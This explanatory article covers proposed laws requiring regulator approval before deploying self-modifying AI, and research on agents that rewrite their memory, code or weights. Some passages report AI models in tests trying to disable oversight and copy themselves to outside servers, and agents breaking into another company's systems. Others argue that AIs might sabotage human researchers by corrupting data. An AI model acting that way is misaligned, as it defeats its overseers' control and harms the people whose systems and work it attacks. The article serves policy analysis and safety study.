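# Requiring permission before autonomous, self-modifying AI is deployed, and punishing reckless deployment without it

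## The proposal and where it stands

Prior authorisation of self-modifying AI is a proposed rule that would require a regulator's approval before anyone deploys an AI system that acts without human direction and can change or improve itself. Deploying such a system without approval would be a crime. Between September and December 2026, legislators in Washington, London and Sacramento announced bills that contain all or part of this rule, or something stricter.

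The rule has three parts. First, it needs to define which systems it covers, because a law covering every program that can adjust itself would include a spam filter that learns from the mail it sorts. Second, a developer must apply for permission and keep the system out of use until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and granted it. Third, the rule makes it a crime to put the system into use without permission, even if nothing goes wrong, much as driving without a licence is illegal even if nobody is hit. The rule would be a ban if developers had no way to get permission, and an ordinary licensing scheme, backed by fines or lawsuits, if deploying without permission were not a crime.

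### The systems in question

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model by running it on enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. After that, the weights determine how the model responds to inputs.

A model alone only turns an input into an output. To make it do longer tasks, developers add ordinary software called agent code (often called a scaffold), which supplies instructions, a memory and tools such as a browser or a command line. The model and agent code together make an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. If someone asks an agent to fix a fault in a company's website, for example, the model proposes a change, and the agent code applies it, runs the tests and sends the results back to the model. If the tests fail, the model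 proposes another change. This repeats until the tests pass or someone stops it, and nobody has to look at the steps in between.

An agent can modify itself if the files it can edit include its own instructions, its agent code, or the script that trains the next version of its weights, because changing these can alter how it behaves later. Most of the legislators have in mind a larger process, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Their bills deal mainly with "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time, and two of the bills deal with superintelligence, roughly an AI that outmatches human beings or the institutions that might restrain it.

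### Bans, licences and duties to report

If a company has an agent that rewrites its own code overnight, a ban stops the company from using it, however good the evidence that it is safe. A licensing rule lets the company use the agent once a regulator approves. A duty to report lets the company use the agent immediately, provided it tells the regulator what it is doing, and the regulator must then find a reason and a legal power to step in.

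If the regulator does nothing, for example because it is short of staff or cannot decide, a licensing requirement keeps the agent off, while a duty to report lets it stay on. Much of the disagreement over AI licensing is about whether it is worse to keep a safe agent off or to leave a dangerous one on.

Real bills combine these tools. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when some condition is met. If that condition is a regulator's approval, the moratorium is a licensing system that has not yet started issuing licences. A legislature can also set a quota, which lets an activity continue without permission up to a limit.

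### Where the idea came from

The American lawyer Matthew Scherer worked out an early version of the proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He proposed that Congress create an agency to test AI systems before they were sold and certify them as safe. Certification would be optional, so companies could still lawfully sell uncertified systems. A company would have limited liability if a certified system hurt someone, but strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, if an uncertified one did.

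Self-improvement became a prominent concern in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This red line has a similar target to the rule discussed here but works very differently. It requires approval from a human rather than a regulator, so an engineer at the company who clicks "yes" would satisfy it, and the statement attached no penalty.

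The licensing scheme came from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. ControlAI set it out in a 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, and then drew up a version for Britain. That version, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would make the government's AI Security Institute a statutory regulator that grants three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Data centres and cloud providers would need a compute licence above 10^17 operations per second, and would have to know who their customers are. A data centre exactly at that limit would take about three years to train a model at the first threshold, so the compute licence would apply to facilities much smaller than the largest projects need. Developers who build on an approved model would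 need an application licence. Approval would be automatic unless their changes made the model significantly more capable, in which case the regulator would review it again.

ControlAI put self-improvement among the things that no licence could permit, under the heading "No AIs Improving AIs", and intended the ban to cover even models too small to need a licence. Under the plan, developers could get permission in advance for big models and for changes that people make to them, but models that improve other models were banned outright. Several of the 2026 bills take one of these two approaches.

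### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Only one current proposal clearly has all three parts of the rule, and less is public about it than about any of the others. It is the Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California. CNBC reported on 28 September 2026 on a summary Khanna had given it, and Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, described the bill's contents the next day. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that rewrite, without human involvement, their central goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Both bans would last until federal safeguards are in place and an agency has approved the activity. People who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

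A new agency would grant the approvals. It would write safety rules for frontier models, license their training and deployment, and regulate the advanced chips that the companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency. Stan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as the companies concerned. AI companies would also have to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Khanna told CNBC that he had drawn on talks with safety non-profits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, rather than on the wishes of AI executives.

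Khanna had apparently not introduced the bill by 29 September; The Next Web, for which Stan writes, had not seen one. Coverage that day was inconsistent. The headline of Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) put the introduction in the future, while the article's summary line put it in the present tense. There seems to be no later press report of an introduction or a published text, though the congressional record would be stronger evidence. For now, anything said about the Human Control Over AI Act rests on a journalist's account of a politician's summary. A criminal law depends on its exact wording, which may turn out to differ from that account.

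### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported its unveiling on 23 September and wrote that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

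According to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause all "advanced AI development" until the new agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. For systems short of superintelligence, the bill therefore leads towards something like Khanna's arrangement, a stop followed by official review. Nobody could apply for permission to build superintelligence, and the agency would supervise the destruction of any system that reached that level. Violators would face prison. The summary does not mention self-improvement, so an agent that rewrites its own code would come under the ban only if it were also powerful enough to count as superintelligent, though the pause might cover it in the meantime.

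The summary gives no bill number, and it is unclear how far the bill has moved since September. Even before the launch, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons on Out-Law, judged the bill unlikely to make progress against a Republican majority in Congress and an administration that favours AI development. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

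### The UK bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by ControlAI, to the House of Commons on 8 September. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. Sobel told the House that such AI would be "capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting attempts to shut it down", according to Out-Law.

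ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers both superintelligence and what it calls precursors, which it treats in three different ways. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep registers of their customers and report to the government. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving certain dangerous skills in their models, such as the ability to break into computer networks. Automated AI research, meaning AI systems doing a substantial part of the work of building AI with little human direction, would be a crime in itself.

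The prohibitions contain no licence. A company could not go to the Secretary of State with evidence that its self-improving system was safe and ask for leave to run it. This is a real change from ControlAI's earlier plan, in which licences did most of the work, and it means that the British bill, for all its severity, lacks the middle part of the rule. (ControlAI's draft need not match the text before Parliament word for word.)

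Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives ordinary MPs a few minutes to argue for their own legislation. Out-Law notes that such bills very rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to support the bill, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government did not consider it the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill was due to have its second reading in the Commons, the first proper debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but it is not clear that any debate took place.

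### The California bills

California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December 2026 with more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The three most relevant here each take a different approach.

SB 11 is the bluntest of the three bills. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the other two, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions it in passing as "an outright moratorium". It appears to be State Senator Jerry McNerney's measure to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, described in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) likewise reported a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 11 would come close to Khanna's proposal if the pause ended with a regulator's approval,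 but would only delay development if it ended on a fixed date.

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would set quotas meant to slow the use of AI to build new AI without stopping it. Frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing their models, and independent evaluators would verify the figures, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Certain findings would allow the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, to restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make developers spend a set share of their computing power on reducing risk, or delay the internal use of a new model, according to Focal News. The bill is aimed at the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the office would adjust the caps every quarter,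 according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Companies below the cap could continue using their models to improve successors without permission.

AB 1 would mainly require disclosure and inspection. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) announces the bill and names two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. The bill would rewrite SB 53, California's existing frontier AI law, and place outside safety auditors in the major companies, as Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would also cover more companies than SB 53 does. In Mowshowitz's reading, it would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and apply to models trained with 10^25 operations or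 more, the same threshold as ControlAI's training licence. Developers would have to assess and report the risk of self-improvement, overseen by a resident evaluator. This is much more than they must do now, but they would not have to wait for approval.

None of the three has gone beyond introduction, and the session doesn't start in earnest until 4 January 2027. Even so, they have better prospects than anything in Washington or London. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November after its agents broke into another company's systems, is a co-sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a major AI safety bill two years ago, but Focal News reports that he and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, have now expressed support for new measures. Mowshowitz endorses both bills and expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form. He makes no such forecast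 for SB 27, and he predicts serious objections to its main provisions.

### Laws already in force

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted the whole rule, and Britain clearly has not. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists gaps in the country's protection against dangerous AI, including statutory access to models, controls on training and internal deployment, and the power to order a developer to stop.

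California has gone further, mostly by requiring disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the risks, but they do not need the Commission's consent before release. China probably comes closest to requiring permission in advance, since companies must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before opening many generative AI services to the public. However, that requirement depends on a service's reach and its influence on public opinion, so it would not cover an agent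 that rewrote itself inside a Chinese company's own laboratory.

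## The argument for permission in advance and criminal penalties

The case for the rule rests on four premises:

1. A system that changes itself can leave the range in which its developer tested it.
2. Some of the harm it might then do would be irreversible, or too large for anyone to pay for, so making the developer pay afterwards is not enough.
3. The dangerous systems form a class that the law can pick out.
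4. Criminal penalties deter or condemn in ways that fines do not.

The first three are reasons to require permission, and the fourth is a reason to make it a crime to go ahead without it.

Premise 3 concerns the law's wording, because developers need to know before anything has gone wrong whether they have to apply. Premise 4 concerns the punishment of individuals. A company can treat a fine as a business expense and leave its shareholders to bear it, but an executive has to serve a prison sentence in person. A conviction also marks the conduct as wrong and not merely expensive. Both premises depend on how the law is drafted and enforced. Premises 1 and 2 are more basic, because if either is false there is much less reason to want the law.

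### Leaving the tested range

A safety test gives evidence about a system as it was when tested. Suppose a developer tests an agent on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent rewrites its instructions for when to ask a person for approval. It may behave as before, but Monday's tests are no longer good evidence that it will.

In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that current safety evaluations are designed for systems whose training ends before deployment. An agent that keeps learning in use could change so much that its original evaluations lose their relevance. Janků also cites evidence that small changes can make a test out of date. Researchers got past a language model's safety training by training it further on a few harmful examples, which can cost as little as $200. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that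 new agent code could give a model dangerous abilities, such as deception and hacking. However, people made all of these changes, in some cases to break the safeguards, so the evidence doesn't show how often a system would make such changes on its own.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a more alarming version of the warning in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a piece on recursive self-improvement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Today's models occasionally show misalignment, meaning they pursue something their developers did not intend. Favaro and Clark write that if models build their successors, these rare faults could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. They add that people might fail to build the tools needed to tell whether this was happening.

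This is a forecast, and Favaro and Clark say that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. They also allow that well-aligned models might find better ways to align their successors, or stop if they can't. But part of the problem is already visible. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code, and human review of that code has become a bottleneck. If people can't read the changes as fast as a system makes them, they will struggle to tell whether the system is still the one they tested.

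Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, with a way for developers in several countries to check that the others have stopped. CNN's full headline for Isidore (2026), *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*, overstated this as a call for a global freeze. Anthropic did not ask for a licensing law either. Favaro and Clark think a pause by one company would mostly change who is in the lead. A national licensing law would do better, since it would bind every developer in the country, but foreign competitors could carry on.

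### Would an AI improve itself?

The usual fear is that a capable AI would improve itself without being told to, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. (Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and he uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

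Salib begins with the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI. A very capable system can have bad goals, and almost any goal gives it a reason to protect itself and gather resources. Alignment, the task of making a powerful system share one's goals, is hard. Salib then argues that a weaker AI has the same reasons to fear a stronger one. If it builds a stronger system with different goals, that system may take its resources or destroy it.

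Salib argues that an AI trained to make paper clips could see its successor as a rival even if it gave the successor the same goal. If that goal counts only the clips an AI makes itself, the two systems compete. Even if a single shared score rewards both, an AI can learn to value something other than what the score rewards. The first AI may have come to value bending metal because it earned its rewards by bending metal into clips, while its successor may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would score better, but an AI that values bending would see it as a failure and a rival for metal.

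Salib cites a real case of this kind of mislearning. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. The paper-clip AI can't avoid this problem by copying its real goal into its successor, because that goal is scattered across billions of weights in a form nobody yet knows how to read.

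An AI would hold back from improving itself only if it saw the danger, and it could stop holding back once it knew how to align its successor. The outcome therefore depends on the order in which AIs gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk, and solving alignment. Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and solve alignment last, because that is the order of difficulty. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI good enough to improve itself would therefore already know that doing so was dangerous, and would wait. Salib predicts that AI progress would level off at around human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it. He thinks they could also enforce this restraint on each other, since there would be few of them at first and they might be able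 to inspect each other's code.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, takes the opposite view that AIs that can improve themselves probably will. The disagreement is largely about whether alignment is as hard for an AI as it is for us. The website suggests that an AI might find a way to make a much more comprehensible AI, one that could understand itself, which would remove the main obstacle Salib describes.

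Even if Salib is right, his argument does little to weaken premise 1. It depends on that premise, since the AI holds back because it can't be sure that the improved system would keep its goals. Salib doubts that an AI would start the process on its own initiative, but people can order it to. He acknowledges that humans could push AI past human ability themselves, and warns in a footnote that they might do so with narrow tools that have no awareness of their own goals. He posted the first version of the paper in May 2023, when such work was mostly hypothetical. Anthropic's staff now routinely hand AI development to Claude, and the company's account of this mentions no reluctance on Claude's part.

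The argument also has little bearing on smaller changes, because an agent that edits its memory or instructions to finish a job isn't building a rival. The reassurance it offers is also odd. Salib suggests that reluctant AIs might sabotage human researchers by corrupting their data and adding bugs to their code. That might slow AI progress, but most regulators would call it a loss of control. A law on deployment applies to the people who give the orders, and it serves much the same purpose whether or not the system would have acted without being told to.

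### Harm that nobody can pay for

Most risky activities don't need a permit. Instead, the law makes people pay for the harm they do, and the prospect of paying makes them careful. This works only if they can pay. A defendant is "judgment-proof" if its assets are smaller than the damages it would owe. It can't lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to worry about any harm beyond that amount.

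Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve the chance. On average it would prevent $500 million of harm a year (0.5% of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $50 million a year in expected damages, and running the risk is cheaper. The company would have no more reason to buy the safeguard if the possible harm were $1 trillion, because it would still have only $10 billion to lose.

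The economist Steven Shavell put this in general form. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. A company whose assets *y* are less than *h* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*. It therefore spends too little on care, and the smaller its assets, the less it spends.

Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, applied the model to autonomous AI, by which he means systems that learn, adapt and are not entirely under human control. If such a system evolves in ways its designers did not intend, the people and companies behind it may be unable to pay for the harm. Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, would then fail both to deter them and to compensate the victims. Kovac concludes that the real question is how to regulate safety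 efficiently in advance. He also opposes giving AI legal personality. Legal personality would hardly help here, since an AI with no money would be judgment-proof from the start.

Kovac's conclusion supports rules that apply before the harm, but these could be technical standards or inspections rather than licences. The size of the harm also matters. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable models, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The bill's heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and many of them could probably pay for a billion-dollar accident. Premise 2 is strongest for much larger disasters and for developers with much less money.

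### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would keep liability and make it stricter. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, he argues that courts should treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, like keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Strict liability would then apply, which would help in cases where an agent has rewritten itself and nobody can identify a human mistake.

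But it would not change the sums above. A company with $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, whether or not the victim has to prove carelessness. Weil accepts that liability has this limit. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and an AI that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

In his academic work, Weil proposes a partial remedy, which is to award punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the disaster that might have happened. If an accident did $10 million of harm but had one chance in a thousand of doing $100 billion, the court could add $100 million. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. With this approach, Weil rejects premise 2 for any disaster that smaller accidents are likely to precede. The approach offers much less protection against a system whose first serious failure does more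 harm than anyone can pay for.

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay claims against the company. An insurer that had to cover the whole $100 billion in the example would save $500 million a year in expected claims if the company bought the safeguard, and could cut the premium by the same amount. But the safeguard pays for itself only when the company's assets and insurance together reach $60 billion, so a law requiring a $20 billion policy would not make the safeguard worth buying.

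Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce risk enough to outweigh this. Some have enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged superficial compliance. For frontier AI, Trout favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research. He does not compare insurance with licensing in any depth.

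Supporters of this kind of insurance mandate accept that developers can't cover the worst losses alone. They reject the second half of premise 2, that liability is therefore not enough, because they rely on insurers to make liability adequate. In practice, the mandate would come close to a private licensing system, since a developer that no insurer would cover could not lawfully operate.

### Monitoring, shutdown and audits

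Three bills from the summer of 2026 would have the federal government do more than rely on lawsuits, but none would require developers to get approval for a particular system before deploying it.

The lightest is the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems and test for this ability before deployment. Under testing agreements between developers and the government, it could also ask developers how much of this work happens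 without human review. Those requests might not reach a developer that had never signed an agreement.

Whitesides accepts premise 1, and warns that small glitches could "snowball" once machines train machines. His bill fits less well with premise 3. If Washington is "essentially flying blind", as he puts it, then it cannot yet tell which systems are dangerous enough to need a licence. The bill provides for gathering that information first, and developers could continue their work in the meantime.

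The AI Kill Switch Act conflicts mainly with premise 2. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use it. This assumes somebody would notice the danger in time to stop it. The bill's one clear advantage over a licence is that it would still be useful if a system passed every test and changed afterwards.

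The switch is the weak point because a developer may have no way to turn off a copy of a model on someone else's server. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that backs the bill, says in the same release that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Lieu's office also cites the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, during a test. A permission rule that covered only public release would not have prevented that attack.

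The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, goes furthest. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and an independent auditor would check every year that they were following it. The largest would also have to hire a verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were good enough, including for models in internal use, and to report to the government at least every six months. The verifier would need a licence, but the developer would only have to register, pay a fee and submit to the checks, and could generally keep its models running during verification. Breaches of the transparency and audit duties would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the bill does not rely on premise 4 for those duties.

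Obernolte's bill also exposes a gap in the argument for permission. Someone could accept that systems drift from their tested behaviour and that damages come too late, yet still prefer repeated inspection to a licence. The case for a licence also depends on the assumption that serious harm could occur before an inspector found the problem. That is plausible for an agent that rewrites itself every night, since it could go through about 180 versions between six-monthly reports. But the same agent would be a problem for a licensing regulator, who would have approved only the first version.

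## The ways an AI system can change itself

How far an agent can differ from the version a regulator approved depends on which parts of itself it can change. The shallowest changes are to its notes, which anyone can open and read. Deeper changes are to its tools and agent code, its weights, and the model that will replace it. A system may also be able to change its goals, or the controls that contain it and shut it down. Researchers or ordinary users have already run systems that make each of these changes, at least in part.

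### Memory and instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as Telegram and Discord. According to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), the agent has full access to its owner's machine and connects to services such as email and financial platforms. OpenClaw uses a model from a company such as Anthropic or Google and does not change that model's weights.

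A model retains nothing between sessions, so OpenClaw keeps what it has learned in files. The agent adds to these files as it works, and the agent code puts them into the model's input at the start of every session. If the owner complains about long emails, the agent might write "keep emails short" in a file. From the next session on, the model would receive that line and write shorter emails.

*ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, lists a file called MEMORY.md for an agent's accumulated knowledge and another called SOUL.md for its personality and behavioural guidelines. Both are plain text in the same folder, so an agent can rewrite its own guidelines as easily as it can save a note. An attacker who gets access to the folder can rewrite them too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that the identity files add no abilities and only steer the model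 towards different output.

What an agent saves from earlier work can greatly change how it behaves later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through a set of software repairs three times and condense what it learned into strategies for later use. They then asked it for harmful code. With the strategies, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights stayed the same throughout, and the repairs that produced the strategies were unrelated to the harmful requests.

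In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave leading models a record of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the feedback each had received. In more than 60% of the tests, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the experiment shows what bad records can do, but not how often an agent would write them itself. The models are also more than a year old.

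### Tools and agent code

An agent becomes more capable when it gets new tools. OpenClaw agents install tools as they need them, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab. Users can also add "skills", packages of instructions that may include programs, and online marketplaces offer more than a million of them. Hermes Agent, a similar system, creates its own skills from procedures that worked and revises them later. According to *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), this falls short of general self-evolution because the agent doesn't redesign its own overall structure.

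The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and rewrites its agent code. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, which at first holds one simple coding agent. High scorers with few offspring have the best chance.
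2. The agent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. Most of the changes the agents made to themselves were mundane, such as adding a more precise way to edit files, or trying a task several times and choosing the best attempt.

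The model's weights did not change. The improved code also helped a model that the system had never used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Someone who had tested only the model would have badly underestimated what it could do with the improved code.

The archive also keeps versions that score worse than their parents. This proved useful because the best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues made it build only on its latest working version.

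The agents could not change how the system selected and tested them, or the procedure that turned their test results into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable too, so that an agent could rewrite its own method of improvement. The new system's coding results were similar to the earlier system's, but it also worked on other tasks without people having to adapt it by hand. Its score at predicting whether conferences would accept research papers rose from 0 to 71%, although it started at zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format.

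The researchers tested whether the agents had become better at improving, and not just better at those tasks, by moving them to a new subject, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They froze each agent's method of improvement and used it to produce new versions for 50 rounds. The original method typically produced no improvement, while the evolved methods raised the score from 0 to 63%. Moving the method without the rest of the agent gave almost the same gain. Among other things, the agents had written a tracker for past scores and a memory of what they had tried.

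This is a modest form of recursive self-improvement. The researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating progress. When the transferred agents kept rewriting their methods for 200 rounds, they did not significantly outperform agents that had started from scratch. The model's weights and the tests stayed fixed, as did the selection of agents in the main experiments.

### Weights

People can read changes to notes and code, at least in principle, but they can't read changes to weights in the same way.

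*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. The model receives a short article and writes a "self-edit", which is a list of statements that follow from the article. Standard supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples, then adjusts the model's weights using that list. The updated model answers questions about the article without seeing it. An outer loop repeats this process and trains the model to write the kind of list that led to the best answers.

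Before this training, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the article alone raised this only to 33.5%. Training with lists that the model wrote before the outer loop raised it to 39.7%, and with lists it wrote afterwards, to 47%, slightly better than with lists from the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a model chose how to train itself on each of eight visual puzzles. Its choices led to the right answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% without the outer loop. The researchers had picked these puzzles because the model could solve them with the right training.

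The SEAL model also became worse at answering questions about earlier articles as it took in new ones. A model that has taught itself something new may therefore have lost an ability that an earlier test confirmed.

SEAL leaves adjusting the weights to a standard training procedure. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked ordinary training and let a model with 27 billion weights write new values for them directly. The model received its own graded answers to mathematics problems, could run Python code on a copy of its weights, and could test itself a limited number of times. The model's main fault was that it often repeated itself until it ran out of space.

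In one session, the model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction, *u*, in which that activity differed. It then weakened that direction slightly in two weight matrices, replacing each *W* with *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*. This raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In the best of the later sessions, it found a different change that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

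The results are more modest than the paper's title suggests. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight later sessions that the researchers highlight. Every session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another, and much of the gain came from fixing a single fault. Edits by smaller models from the same family did not help, and one model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. But the most successful sessions took only a few hours on a single graphics processor, so a law that covered only large training runs would miss this kind of change.

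### A successor model

A model that helps build its successor doesn't change itself, but the result is much the same for the people affected, because they end up dealing with a different system. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Salib applies his argument about successors equally to an AI that edits its own code.

Building a better model takes a long series of experiments. Someone has to choose a problem, design an experiment, write the code, run it and decide what the result means. Models already do much of the coding. Choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results require what AI researchers call research taste. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post on Anthropic's June article about self-improvement, reports that Anthropic still considered research taste a human strength.

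*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested AI models on eight research tasks of the kind that AI laboratories work on, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

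The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The average is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end is slightly better than the best human attempts.

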